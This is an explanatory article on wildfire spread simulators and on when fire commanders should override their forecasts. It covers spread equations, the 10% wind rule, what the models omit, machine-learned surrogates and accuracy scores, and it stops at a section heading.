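# When operators should override model forecasts in emergencies: the record of wildfire spread prediction

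## Who makes fire forecasts, who uses them, and what overriding one means

A wildfire forecast estimates where a fire will go over the coming hours or days, how fast it will travel and how intensely it will burn. Fire agencies in Australia, Canada and the United States make these forecasts by hand or, increasingly, with fire spread simulators, which predict a fire's growth from weather, fuel, terrain and ignition data. Commanders use the forecasts to decide where to place crews, where to hold a fire and which towns to warn. They override a forecast when they consider it but act differently from what it indicates.

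For example, a forecast map might put the afternoon edge of a fire two kilometres short of a town, while a crew radios that embers are landing beyond that edge and lighting the grass. The incident controller (incident commander in the US), who is in charge of the response, has a few minutes to choose between warning the town, which the map gives no reason to do, and waiting to see what the embers start.

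When a crew reports spotting, meaning new fires lit by wind-carried embers ahead of the main front, the case for overriding the forecast depends largely on which program produced it. Some simulators leave spotting out. Natural Resources Canada's *Prometheus* (2026), a short guide to the Canadian simulator of that name, lists it among the processes that the program does not model. A controller using a Prometheus map therefore has a strong reason to override the forecast. If the program does model spotting, it has already made some allowance for embers. The same report then points to a wrong input, perhaps the wind, and a new run may resolve the discrepancy if there is time for one.

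Huston, in *On the Use of Fire Behavior Models for Decision Support*, worked through such a case for the US National Weather Service. The Howard Fire of June 2007 burned more than 650 hectares in a little over nine hours and reached the western edge of Pocatello, Idaho. In 2011 Huston re-ran it in a simulator for a table-top exercise with a local incident commander. By two in the morning the simulated fire was 0.4 kilometres from a housing subdivision. The map did not show the houses burning, but Huston took it as confirmation of the threat and as grounds for evacuating the subdivision and moving engines there up to nine hours before the flames came near. The exercise is weak evidence of how good the forecast would have been on the day, because Huston had already fitted the wind to the actual fire. But Huston surely read the map correctly. A forecast fire edge 400 metres from houses indicates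 danger to them, so evacuating them does not override the forecast. Evacuation would become an override if the forecast edge were far enough away, and how far depends on how large the simulator's errors usually are.

### From the ignition report to the warning

A simulator run starts with the place where the fire began, the weather forecast, and maps of the vegetation and terrain. *Established and emerging uses of predictive services in Victoria* (Begg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with four fire behaviour analysts and 21 officers who use the analysts' work in Victoria, the Australian state with the longest record of using simulators in this way. When someone enters a new fire in the state's system, a simulator produces the first map automatically, without an analyst. One senior commander spoke of having the result after "two or five minutes". Crews put out most fires at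 this stage, and the map is then set aside.

If a fire escapes the first crews, a fire behaviour analyst takes over the forecast. The analyst runs simulators or hand methods during the fire, corrects the results and briefs commanders. Several interviewees wanted a rough map from the analyst within the first 20 to 30 minutes, even one on a whiteboard. For a fast-growing fire that threatens communities, an operations officer put the limit at 15 minutes to an hour. Under CSIRO's *PyroPage* (2017), a guidance note from Australia's national science agency, analysts should test predictions against direct observations of fuel, weather and fire behaviour. They should also understand every assumption in the model, because they have to explain its limits to others.

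Analysts often make their forecasts from a central control centre, far from the fire. Neale, Vergani and colleagues (2021), in *'Any prediction is better than none'?*, surveyed 208 Australian officers who use predictions. About 54 per cent wanted an analyst in every incident management team, which no Australian jurisdiction required. The officers also preferred talking to an analyst, in person or by telephone, to receiving a printed map.

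The controller weighs the forecast against other information, such as crews' reports, road conditions and the opinions of people who know the country. One officer told Begg and colleagues about asking a local team member whether a map looked right. Neale and colleagues gave their respondents a scenario in which a distant analyst and a local fire manager disagreed about which of two fires was more dangerous. On average, the respondents would have committed 51.1 per cent of their resources on the analyst's advice and 48.9 per cent on the local manager's. This average combines officers who would split their crews as a hedge with officers who sided firmly with one adviser. A third of the invited officers answered the questionnaire, and they did so at leisure, so the result is a poor guide to what controllers do during a fire.

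Public information officers turn the judgement about danger into a warning. In Victoria they use the analysts' maps to place the warning areas that residents see on the VicEmergency phone app. Those maps often show a worst case, so the officers refine them before release. Residents therefore usually see a warning area without the forecast it is based on, although agencies in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory published prediction maps on social media during the 2019–20 fire season.

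In the United States, much of this happens in one web application, the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS). When Huston described it, a dispatcher could run its quick automated models, but the more demanding ones required a fire behaviour specialist. The incident commander directs the crews, while the agencies involved write and approve a strategy for the fire in WFDSS. The strategy becomes an official record when it is published, according to the WFDSS website. In many states, a sheriff or another local official issues evacuation orders, so the person who reads the forecast and the person who orders an evacuation may work for different governments.

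American forecasts have also tended to arrive late. Huston found that in south-east Idaho in 2010 specialists generally modelled a fire two or more days after its discovery, well after the first afternoon's decisions had been made. Neale and colleagues summarise interviews with WFDSS users, which suggest that managers mostly use the system to document or justify choices they have already made.

### Four acts that pass for overriding

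People in the field use the word "override" loosely. Natural Resources Canada, for example, describes Prometheus users overriding default inputs with local knowledge. These users are correcting inputs, such as a wind forecast or vegetation map that may be wrong for one valley, rather than disagreeing with the simulator. *Spark* (O'Brien, 2025), a presentation on the newest Australian simulator, shows how an analyst can lay a "mask" over part of the landscape so that the program uses the observed weather or fuel there. The analyst still accepts the simulator's result.

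The boundary between changing an input and overriding a forecast is not always clear. An analyst who thinks a predicted fire looks too small can raise the wind speed until it looks right, and the record will show only a change of input. Huston lowered the wind speed by three to five miles an hour so that the simulated fire would reach a ridge and back down the far slope at the times observers had seen the real fire do so. Observations of the fire, though not of the wind, justified that change. Without any observation, adjusting the wind is a way of overriding the forecast.

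Correcting the output means redrawing it openly. The analyst either keeps the model run but moves the predicted fire edge outwards to allow for embers, or sets the run aside and draws a new shape by hand. A planning officer told Begg and colleagues that a hand-drawn prediction is still a model, but with "a different set of experiences and values sitting behind it". Victoria's information officers also correct the output when they refine it. An officer who trims a worst-case map into a smaller warning area may think of this as editing for clarity, but people in the area left out get a different message from the one the forecast supports.

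A controller can also leave the forecast map unchanged and act against it, for example by warning a town outside the predicted fire edge. This kind of override is the easiest to review afterwards, because a reviewer can compare the original forecast with the decision and the area that burned. When an analyst corrects the forecast instead, the simulator's original output may be lost unless somebody saves it.

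Some commanders never look at a simulator's forecast, so they do not override it, even though their decisions may differ from what it would have indicated. *What makes a good fire simulator?* (Symon, Neale and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 21 simulator users, one of whom, from Western Australia, reported that certain colleagues ask only for manual predictions because they "think the simulator is rubbish". Controllers who never receive a forecast map do not override it either, and some of the accurate maps that Victorian analysts drew on 7 February 2009 never reached the controllers.

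Only correcting the output and acting against the forecast are full overrides, because in both cases a person has seen the forecast and judged otherwise. The distinction affects who has to change what. The fault lies in judgement or training if a controller saw a correct map and dismissed it, but in communication if the map never reached the controller, and advice about trusting simulators would not have fixed that.

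Deference, the opposite of an override, means acting on the forecast without changing it. It can be as thoughtless as refusing a forecast. Another of Symon and colleagues' interviewees complained that too many people "just take the simulation as the reality" when they could go and look at the fire. Deference can also be defensive. One officer in the survey by Neale and colleagues would have favoured the analyst over the local manager because that choice would hold up in a later inquiry.

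### Towards caution or towards reassurance

An override towards caution treats the danger as greater than the forecast indicates, as when controllers warn a town outside the predicted area. An override towards reassurance treats the danger as smaller, as when they withhold a warning from a town inside that area because the local crew thinks the fire is dying down. If the first kind is mistaken, a town evacuates unnecessarily, but if the second is mistaken, people are still at home when the fire arrives. A single rule about how readily controllers should override forecasts would treat these errors as equally serious.

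The fire at Gracemere, a Queensland town of 8,000 people, shows how controllers might have overridden a forecast because it seemed too severe. On 28 November 2018, the first day the state's fire danger rating ever reached Catastrophic, a small fire started outside the town. According to the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, a simulator indicated that the fire could reach the town, and the authorities evacuated it. The fire did reach the town. Doug Smith, who led the state's response, recalled that Queensland crews had no experience of such heat, so controllers relying on local experience would have had good reason to think the forecast exaggerated. The example deserves somewhat less weight because the centre's predecessor funded the simulator, Smith sat on the centre's board, and the centre chose this single fire because the forecast came true.

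A single decision can be more cautious than the forecast about one place and less cautious about another. In the scenario of two fires, a controller does this by accepting the analyst's ranking but sending most crews to the local manager's fire. Other decisions look like overrides but are not. Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service told Falconer (2026), in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response*, that a model might lack the information that residents at the end of a road have no vehicles. A commander who evacuates that road early for that reason still accepts the predicted arrival time, but also considers how long the residents need to leave.

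### How simulators came into use

Mark Finney developed the American simulator FARSITE, which the US Forest Service published in 1998. It uses weather data and maps of fuel and terrain to calculate how a fire's edge spreads, and specialists ran it on desktop computers. In 2005 the federal fire agencies commissioned WFDSS to replace a system for recording decisions that was more than 30 years old. They built several fire models into it, including FARSITE and FSPro, which estimates the probability that a fire will reach each place within a set number of days. The Forest Service began using WFDSS in spring 2009, and the other federal fire agencies followed in 2010.

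Alberta led the development of Prometheus with other Canadian agencies. Tymstra's *Development and structure of Prometheus* describes it as a program to help managers foresee the probable consequences of their decisions. By 2012 the province was using it to judge the threat to communities and how long they would have to evacuate if the weather changed, according to the Government of Alberta's *Modeling spread of fire* (2012). Each run of Prometheus predicts a single fire perimeter. Natural Resources Canada's *Fire Growth Models* (2026) compares it with FireSTARR, a newer companion that runs thousands of simulations and maps the relative likelihood that the fire will reach each place.

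In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Melbourne looked at two foreign simulators and judged them hard to adapt to Australian conditions. Kevin Tolhurst and the programmer Derek Chong began developing Phoenix RapidFire in 2005. Victoria began formal training for fire behaviour analysts in 2007, and according to Neale and May, analysts and simulators entered Australian fire agencies over the same decade. In February 2021 CSIRO and AFAC, the national council of fire and emergency services, agreed to develop a common national simulator, Spark Operational. AFAC's *Spark Operational 1.3.0* (2025) announced a version that can run up to 20 variants of a fire together, each modelling spotting and smoke plumes.

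The older programs are still in use alongside their replacements. AFAC's *Fire prediction simulators* still lists Phoenix as available under licence, and O'Brien reported in May 2025 that the New South Wales Rural Fire Service was using Phoenix to map risk and hoped to run Spark with it.

| Simulator | Country | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARSITE | United States | In use as a desktop program | WFDSS |
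| FSPro | United States | Runs inside the rebuilt WFDSS, the official system for federal fires since 26 March 2025 | WFDSS |
| Prometheus | Canada | In use for individual fires; no longer updated | Natural Resources Canada |
| FireSTARR | Canada | Models every fire in the country up to six times a day; still in development | Natural Resources Canada |
| Phoenix RapidFire | Australia | Available under commercial licence | AFAC |
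| Spark Operational | Australia | Some agencies have adopted it; AFAC licenses it to members for testing and trials | AFAC |

In the United States, the WFDSS team lost 80 per cent of its development staff for the 2026 financial year and planned no new features. In Australia, AFAC admits that many experts do not yet trust current models in critical operations without thorough manual checking. The admission carries some weight because AFAC part-owns Phoenix and helped to build Spark. Natural Hazards Research Australia's *What makes a good fire simulator?* (2026) adds that Australian agencies rely on simulators for high-consequence decisions without an agreed standard of fitness for purpose. Its researchers tried to set numerical benchmarks with the people who run the programs, but gave up because the answers varied too much with the user and the situation. Australian controllers therefore have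 no agreed figure for how accurate a simulator must be before they should defer to its forecast.

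## How a simulator turns weather, fuel and terrain into a fire map

Without an agreed standard of accuracy, a controller has to judge each map by its inputs and by what the program cannot calculate. Every simulator named so far calculates how fast fire would travel at each place and moves the fire's edge across the map at those speeds.

### One run, step by step

A run starts from the ignition point of a new fire, or from the latest mapped perimeter of one that has burned for hours, and either can be wrong. In *An evaluation of wildland fire simulators used operationally in Australia*, Fox-Hughes, Bridge and colleagues tested four simulators on ten fires from 2013 to 2016. To see how much such errors mattered, they also simulated the fires with ignition times up to 30 minutes early or late and ignition points up to 200 metres away.

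The program then reads the weather forecast, which comes as a grid. For those ten fires, the Bureau of Meteorology's grids gave average temperature, humidity and wind over cells six kilometres wide, or three in Victoria and Tasmania. Fuel and terrain maps are much finer. *Fire-EnSF* (Shi, Wang and Liu, 2025) lists the eight layers that FARSITE needs: elevation, steepness, the direction each slope faces, vegetation class, and the tree canopy's height, cover, density and lowest branch height. Its cells were 30 metres wide. One six-kilometre weather cell covers 40,000 cells of that size, so a fire map can show individual gullies even though the wind used to make it is averaged over several valleys.

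The program also needs the moisture of the vegetation, which nobody measures cell by cell. Analysts usually estimate it from temperature and humidity. In a research study, Shi and colleagues found gaps in the moisture data they tried, so they assumed 6 per cent moisture for the finest dead fuel everywhere.

The program uses these inputs to calculate the fire's speed at points along its edge, moves the edge, and repeats the calculation until the forecast period ends. It then shows the fire's spread as a set of nested outlines, often one for each hour, which a controller can use to estimate arrival times. If the calculated speeds are right, fire should reach a farm between the 3 pm and 4 pm outlines during that hour.

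### The spread equation

Most American systems take the speed from an equation that Richard Rothermel, an engineer at the US Forest Service, published in 1972. Andrews (2018), in *The Rothermel Surface Fire Spread Model and Associated Developments*, sets it out in full. Rothermel treated a spreading fire as a series of ignitions. The speed is the heat that reaches the fuel ahead, divided by the heat that this fuel needs before it ignites:

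R = I_R ξ (1 + φ_w + φ_s) / (ρ_b ε Q_ig)

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R | Rate of spread (feet per minute) | Speed of the front, running with the wind and up the slope |
| I_R | Reaction intensity (Btu per square foot per minute) | Heat that each unit area of the burning front releases; a Btu is a British thermal unit |
| ξ | Propagating flux ratio | Share of that heat that warms the fuel just ahead, on flat ground without wind |
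| φ_w | Wind factor | Extra heating due to wind; zero in calm air |
| φ_s | Slope factor | Extra heating due to slope; zero on flat ground |
| ρ_b | Bulk density (pounds per cubic foot) | Weight of dry fuel in each cubic foot of the fuel layer |
| ε | Effective heating number | Share of each fuel particle that has reached ignition temperature when flaming starts |
| Q_ig | Heat of preignition (Btu per pound) | Heat that one pound of fuel needs in order to ignite |

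If the wind factor is 9 and the slope factor is 2, the fire travels twelve times as fast as it would on flat ground in calm air. Moisture enters the equation twice, because damp fuel needs more heat to ignite and gives off less. In Andrews's formulas, raising the moisture of fine dead fuel from 5 to 10 per cent increases Q_ig, the heat needed for ignition, from 306 to 362 and lowers I_R, the rate of heat release. For fuel that stops carrying fire at 25 per cent moisture, the two changes together slow the fire by about 29 per cent. A modest error in the humidity forecast can therefore shift the predicted arrival time considerably.

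Rothermel worked out the equation's terms by burning beds of wood shavings and sticks in a laboratory, and added data from Australian grass fires. Frank Albini, who later joined the same laboratory and revised the equation, credited its success partly to "bold extrapolation, and luck". The equation covers a steady fire in fuel within about six feet of the ground. It does not cover fire in the tree crowns, for which FARSITE uses separate equations.

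### How the Australian models differ

Australian researchers mostly fitted their equations directly to the speeds of observed fires, with different equations for different vegetation. Cruz, Gould and colleagues counted 22 equations in operational use in *A Guide to Rate of Fire Spread Models for Australian Vegetation* (2015). *An empirical-based model for predicting the forward spread rate of wildfires* (Cruz, Cheney and colleagues, 2021) presents Vesta Mk 2, a newer equation for eucalypt forest fitted to experimental fires and wildfires. CSIRO has coded it for Spark.

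*The Vesta Mk 2 rate of fire spread model* (Cruz, 2021) describes the model's seven inputs: the wind speed in the open, a factor that reduces it to the wind speed under the trees, the moisture of fine dead fuel, a drought score from 0 to 10, the weight of litter and low plants, the height of the understorey, and the slope. The model uses these to calculate three speeds, for a fire in the litter, a fire that has climbed into shrubs and bark, and a fire that involves the whole forest up to the crowns. It then averages the three, weighting each by the probability that the fire is in that state. The speed doubles for every 10 degrees of uphill slope.

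Rothermel's equation can describe a fuel bed that nobody has burned, since a user only has to enter its properties, whereas a fitted equation is safest for conditions like those in its data. In the 2019–20 season, analysts at the New South Wales Rural Fire Service made more than 4,500 predictions, and no single forest model suited the whole range of fire behaviour. They had to use their judgement to switch between models as fires grew and died down, which is one reason the service helped to pay for Vesta Mk 2.

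The approaches also handle embers differently. Vesta Mk 2 was fitted to fires, many of which threw embers up to about five kilometres ahead, so its speeds already include the effect. An operator who sees spot fires a kilometre beyond a Vesta-based edge and moves the whole edge outwards to allow for them counts that effect twice. FARSITE calculates spotting separately, and the analyst sets the probability that an ember starts a fire. Shi and colleagues turned spotting off by setting it to zero. When embers land beyond the mapped edge, the controller needs to know which spread equation and settings the run used, as well as which program.

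### Three ways of moving the edge

FARSITE, Prometheus and Phoenix use a method based on Christiaan Huygens's seventeenth-century explanation of how waves travel. The program treats every point on the fire's edge as a new ignition and draws the small ellipse that a fire starting there would burn in one time step. Stronger wind makes the ellipse longer and narrower. The outer boundary of all the ellipses becomes the fire's new edge. This gives smooth outlines, but when two parts of a fire meet, the outline crosses itself and the program has to cut out the loops. The number of points also grows with the fire, as Shi and colleagues showed in four FARSITE runs.

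Australis, a Western Australian simulator, is a cellular automaton. Programs of this type divide the land into cells, each of which is unburnable, unburned, burning or burned out, and apply a rule for how fire passes from one cell to the next. Yu, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A probabilistic approach to wildfire spread prediction*, use a rule based on chance:

p_burn = p_h (1 + p_veg)(1 + p_den) p_wind p_slope

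The probability that a burning cell ignites a particular neighbour in the next time step, p_burn, starts from a base probability, p_h. The terms p_veg and p_den adjust this base for canopy cover and density, and p_wind and p_slope multiply it for wind and slope. If the base probability is 0.3, the vegetation terms are zero, the ground is flat and the wind factor is 2, the downwind neighbour ignites with probability 0.6. Because ignition is random, two runs from the same start can differ. On a square grid, fire can move in only eight directions, which may give the outline false corners.

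Spark uses the level set method. It gives every cell a number, ψ, which starts as the cell's distance from the fire's edge, positive outside the fire and negative inside it. The edge is wherever ψ equals zero. The program lowers ψ over time according to the fire's local speed, R, following the equation ∂ψ/∂t + R|∇ψ| = 0, where |∇ψ| is how steeply ψ changes across the map. If a fire is moving at three kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a minute, ψ in a cell 300 metres ahead falls to zero after six minutes. Two fires that meet become one region of negative numbers, so the program has no loops to cut out of the fire's edge, which helps when many spot fires join.

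The choice of spread equation usually matters more to a controller than the choice of method. Fox-Hughes and colleagues tested three set-ups of Spark with different spread models, so a controller who knows only that a map came from Spark does not know how the program calculated the fire's speed.

### A check that takes seconds

In dry, windy weather, a fire in forest or shrubland advances at about a tenth of the average wind speed in the open. In a wind of 55 kilometres an hour, it covers about 5.5 kilometres in an hour and reaches a town 11 kilometres downwind in about two hours. If the simulator's map shows the fire arriving in five hours, someone should find out why the two estimates differ before anyone relies on the later one.

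Cruz and Alexander (2019), in *The 10% wind speed rule of thumb*, used 118 runs of intense wildfires in conifer forest, eucalypt forest and shrubland to derive the rule that a fire advances at 10 per cent of the wind speed. The best fit was 8.2 per cent, which they rounded up to make mental calculation easier, so the rule tends to overstate a fire's speed. Its average error was 42 per cent in dry fuel and winds above 30 kilometres an hour, about the same as that of full spread models in such conditions, and 122 per cent in damper fuel and lighter wind. In a test on 88 other runs, reported in CSIRO's *Evaluating the 10% wind speed rule of thumb* (2021), the rule came within 35 per cent for most fires faster than two kilometres an hour and overpredicted slower ones.

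The Rognac fire in southern France, on 10 August 2016, closely fits the 10 per cent rule. Cruz and Alexander, in *Evaluating the 10% Wind Speed Rule of Thumb*, put the wind at 55 kilometres an hour and the fire's speed at 5.3 kilometres an hour over about the first 80 minutes. They presumably chose the case because it fits so well, but it also shows how much a bad rule can underestimate a fire's speed. Firefighters in southern France have used a figure of 3 per cent, which would have predicted under 1.7 kilometres an hour.

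CSIRO (2019) recommends the one-tenth rule for established fires when fine dead fuel moisture is 7.5 per cent or less and winds are above 30 kilometres an hour. In cured grassland, Cruz, Alexander and Kilinc found that fires spread at about 20 per cent of the wind speed across 58 fires, so the rule would predict only about half the actual speed there. Cruz and Alexander advise against using it for a run that is entirely uphill or downhill, and urge care after a sharp wind change. The rule requires the average wind speed measured ten metres above open ground. American fire forecasts give wind speed at 6.1 metres, which must be multiplied by 1.15 to convert it.

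If the rule and the map both use the same wind forecast, their agreement is no evidence that the forecast is right, so the operator should apply the rule with a measured wind where there is one. A disagreement is a stronger reason to doubt the map when the rule predicts faster spread. When the map predicts faster spread, the simulator may have accounted for grass or an uphill run, and an operator who trusted the rule instead would be choosing the more reassuring forecast on cruder evidence.

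### What the models leave out, and how it looks from the ground

Even in conditions that suit Vesta Mk 2, Cruz advises users to expect an error of at least 40 per cent either way, so a fire forecast to spread at 3 kilometres an hour could travel at anything from 1.8 to 4.2. The model also predicts average speed over an hour or more. Real fires surge and stall, so a front that has hardly moved for ten minutes is not yet a reason to doubt the map. Some events, however, show that a fire is behaving in ways the program cannot calculate.

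In mass spotting, embers land thickly between one and five kilometres ahead, and the fires they light can merge and burn as one mass. Vesta Mk 2 does not model this, and Cruz expects it to predict too slow a fire. From the ground or the air, observers would see many patches burning at once, spreading in different directions and drawing together, instead of a single front. The model also leaves out separate fires more than five kilometres ahead, although observers have confirmed spotting at about 30 kilometres. Such a fire may wander in the light, shifting wind beneath the smoke column until the main fire overruns it, or it may spread independently. Cruz writes that the distance at which it escapes the column's influence is unknown, but might be 10 to 15 kilometres. If a crew sees it moving steadily with the main wind, the analyst should treat it as a new ignition and start another simulation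 from there.

A large fire draws in air and can change the wind around it, but most operational simulators use the forecast wind as if the fire were not there. Some programs calculate fire and atmosphere together, but Shi and colleagues note that one run may take several hours. Sharples et al., in *Dynamic simulation of the Cape Barren Island fire*, describe one effect, in which whirling air created by the fire drives it sideways across steep slopes that face away from the wind. A flank moving across the wind near the top of such a slope is a sign of this effect. An upright smoke column is a less certain sign that the fire is changing the wind around it. CSIRO suggests that strong wind tilts the column away from the flames and so weakens its effect on them, which implies that a fire under an upright column is harder to predict. Sharples (2023), in *Fire coalescence and mass spot fire dynamics*,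 reports a simplified method that could let simulators include some of these effects and still run fast enough for use during a fire.

A simulator changes the wind direction at the hour given in the forecast, so if the change comes early or late, the map is wrong about both where and when the fire will spread. A wind change can also greatly increase the area burned. If a fire 15 kilometres long and two wide is moving at three kilometres an hour, its head burns about six square kilometres in an hour. If the wind then swings round to blow across the fire, the long flank becomes the head and, at the same speed, burns 45 square kilometres in an hour. Cruz and Alexander attribute more than half of Australia's documented wildfire deaths to changes of this sort. In two such runs in 1983, the spread predicted by the one-tenth rule was about a third too slow. Vesta Mk 2 does not model how a flank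 becomes a head. The most useful warning is a wind shift, earlier or later than forecast, reported by weather stations and crews on the side the change is coming from, usually the west or south-west in Victoria. At the fire, the smoke swings round and a quiet flank flares up, but by then people beside that flank may have no time to leave.

**House-to-house spread.** Researchers developed the spread equations for vegetation. *A Hierarchical Classification of Wildland Fire Fuels for Australian Vegetation Types* sorts built-up areas into three classes by the number of houses per hectare, which does not describe how one burning house ignites the next. Other fuel maps treat towns as unburnable, so the predicted fire stops at the first street. A forecast made with such a map is no evidence that the houses are safe. Operators can recognize house-to-house spread when houses catch fire one after another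 while the trees and gardens between them are still green. But buildings do not always make a fire worse than forecast. The Rognac fire's head broke up and slowed when it reached industrial and urban areas.

Some simulators can include the work of fire crews, but Fox-Hughes and colleagues switched that part off and chose fires that had burned largely unchecked. A run without suppression predicts where the fire would go if nobody fought it. Where crews have held a section of the fire's edge, and it is black and no longer smoking, the map overstates the threat to the land behind it. Operators can reasonably treat that threat as lower than the map shows, but only for the wind in which the line has held. If a wind change is due, the map's forecast for that land still applies.

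### Spread models that learn from examples

Machine-learned models learn how fire spreads from examples instead of using a spread equation. Researchers give a neural network many pairs of maps, one showing a fire and its surroundings and the other showing the area burned some time later, and adjust the network until it can reproduce the later map from the earlier one. The main attraction is speed. *Probabilistic Wildfire Spread Prediction Using an Autoregressive Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Kang and Kim, 2025) presents its model as a faster alternative to FARSITE. One network generates the next fire map, and a second is trained to distinguish generated maps from the reference maps, which pushes the first to produce sharp, realistic edges. Each step takes about a second on a desktop computer, so a user can run a hundred variants and count how often each place burns.

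Few real fires have hourly maps, so researchers often train models on simulator output instead. Yu and colleagues ran a cellular automaton over the landscapes of two Californian fires and trained a network to imitate the results. Its errors were about 69 per cent smaller than those of a conventional network of the same design, but the test measured agreement with the automaton, not with the two fires. They also fixed the wind at 5 metres a second, about half the average they list for one of the fires, the Chimney Fire of 2016, so the training data included no wind changes. A model trained on simulator output generally leaves out whatever the simulator leaves out, and the signs described above are reasons to doubt its maps too.

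Other researchers train models on satellite records of real fires. Shi and colleagues cite a Google network that predicts whether fire will reach each place by the next day. These records capture the effects of embers, fire-made winds and firefighting crews, but a daily forecast is too coarse for deciding whether to warn a town this afternoon. Shi and colleagues instead used FARSITE, with a machine-learning technique to correct its predicted perimeter from satellite observations as the fire grew.

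The simulators that agencies run on active fires, such as FARSITE, Phoenix and Prometheus, still use spread equations. The learned model closest to government service was built by the Montreal institute Mila and Natural Resources Canada to imitate BurnP3+, a Canadian simulator. According to BetaKit's *Mila, federal researchers develop AI tool to better predict wildfire behaviour* (2026), it was trained on simulation maps, runs 800 to 3,400 times faster than the original and will replace it. It is meant for planning rather than forecasting active fires, and takes hours instead of months to map which areas are likely to burn and how intensely. NYU Tandon's *A New Physics-informed AI Tool Aims to Predict Wildfire Spread* describes a system for active fires that is in early testing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built another, described in *A Simulation-Grounded Agentic VLM Framework for Wildfire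 Monitoring and Reporting*, which estimates wind, moisture and fire behaviour from aerial video by comparing it with artificial clips made from simulator runs. They state that its reports lack operational validation.

Shi and colleagues think the main barrier to using learned models in fire management is the lack of explanation for their predictions, rather than their accuracy. An analyst who doubts a FARSITE map can trace the fire's predicted speed to a wind value or a fuel class, change that input and rerun the program. With most learned models, the analyst can still change the wind and see how the prediction changes, but has no equation to check whether that change makes sense.

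## How accurate fire spread forecasts are

Researchers test a simulator by running it on past fires and comparing the predicted mapped burn area, direction of spread or speed of the fire front with what happened. A forecast may be good on one of these measures and poor on another, so an accuracy figure means little unless readers know which one it refers to.

### Comparing the map with the burnt area

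An evaluator lays the forecast over a map of the burnt land and measures three areas. Hits (H) are land that the forecast showed burning and that did burn. False alarms (FA) are land that the forecast showed burning but that did not burn, and misses (M) are land that burned outside the forecast area. Fox-Hughes and colleagues combine these areas in three ratios:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
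| Threat score | H / (H + FA + M) | Overlap as a share of all land that was forecast to burn, did burn, or both |
| Probability of detection | H / (H + M) | Share of the burnt land that the forecast covered |
| Success ratio | H / (H + FA) | Share of the forecast area that burned |

An operator who knows only a forecast's threat score cannot tell whether it overestimated or underestimated the burnt area. Suppose a simulator forecasts that 100 square kilometres will burn, 80 do burn, and the two areas overlap by 60. The forecast has 40 square kilometres of false alarms and 20 of misses. Its threat score is 60/120, or 0.5, its probability of detection is 60/80, or 0.75, and its success ratio is 60/100, or 0.6. If the forecast had been 80 and the burnt area 100, with the same overlap, the threat score would still be 0.5, but the fire would have burned 40 square kilometres outside the forecast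 instead of 20.

A fairly good forecast can have a threat score of only 0.5. If it predicts the fire's shape and direction exactly but its speed a third too low, it covers four-ninths of the burnt area, because area grows with the square of distance. Its threat score is then 0.44. If the predicted speed is a third too high, the score is 0.56.

Researchers also use other measures, and their values are not interchangeable. *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* (2026) reports the threat score under its machine-learning name, intersection over union, along with the Dice coefficient, which counts hits twice: 2H / (2H + FA + M). The example forecast has a Dice coefficient of 0.67. The same paper uses Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance but also counts land that neither burned nor was forecast to burn. For the same example forecast,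 kappa is 0.59 if the map covers 500 square kilometres and 0.66 if it covers 10,000. Some evaluators also accept near misses, for example by counting a forecast of fire as correct if a nearby cell burned. *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?* (2026) shows that changing only the matching rule can raise a model's score.

The record of what burned may also be incomplete, because satellites detect fire only when they pass over. In *A Trajectory-Based Mathematical Framework for Wildfire Front Propagation in Heterogeneous Landscapes* (2026), 24 to 44 per cent of the simulated area counts as a false alarm when compared with satellite detections, but some of that land may have burned between passes.

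Duff, Cawson and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Performance Evaluation*, ran two versions of Phoenix on nine Australian fires, five of which burned on 7 February 2009. The areas they list for the version that did better overall give these scores:

| Fire | Burnt (ha) | Forecast (ha) | Probability of detection | Success ratio | Threat score | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murrindindi, 2009 | 21,757 | 28,461 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.2° |
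| Churchill, 2009 | 5,802 | 4,691 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.8° |
| Redesdale, 2009 | 3,850 | 2,723 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 2.8° |
| Beerburrum, 1994 | 2,472 | 2,807 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 12.5° |
| Wangary, 2005 | 45,810 | 26,732 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 4.0° |
| Stawell, 2005 | 7,511 | 12,357 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.5° |
| Bunyip, 2009 | 7,768 | 24,768 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 5.5° |
| Avoca, 1985 | 21,147 | 3,827 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 4.1° |
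| Beechworth, 2009 | 10,939 | 7,939 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 14.9° |

The Bunyip and Avoca forecasts both have low threat scores, but they would have misled a controller in opposite ways. The Bunyip forecast covered almost everything that burned, plus more than twice as much land that did not, so warnings based on it would have reached the right people and many others. At Avoca, all the land in the forecast burned, but the fire covered more than five times the forecast area. Warning only the people inside the forecast would have left out four-fifths of the land that burned. Firefighting can also cause false alarms, as at Stawell, where crews held the fire's flanks in the grassland.

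One version of Phoenix did worse in total than the other but scored higher at Wangary, 0.70 against 0.56. At Churchill it scored 0.26 and the better version scored 0.63. An agency that upgrades its simulator because the average score has improved may therefore get worse forecasts for some fires.

### Errors of direction

The effect of a small error in direction grows with distance. If a fire runs 20 kilometres on a bearing 10 degrees off the forecast, it ends up about 3.5 kilometres from its predicted position (2 × 20 × sin 5°). A fire head three kilometres wide could therefore lie completely outside the forecast area, even if the forecast got the fire's speed and size right.

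Forecasts for two of the nine fires in the table were more than 10 degrees off in direction. Louis and Matthews, in *Fire spread prediction using a lagged weather forecast ensemble*, used Phoenix with two sources of weather data to forecast a grass fire that burned beside the Hume Highway at Coolac, New South Wales, in November 2014. The fire ran about 20 degrees to the right of every forecast. Louis and Matthews suspect that a nearby range funnelled the wind. Over 20 kilometres, a 20-degree error would put the fire nearly seven kilometres from its forecast position.

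### Four simulators and ten fires

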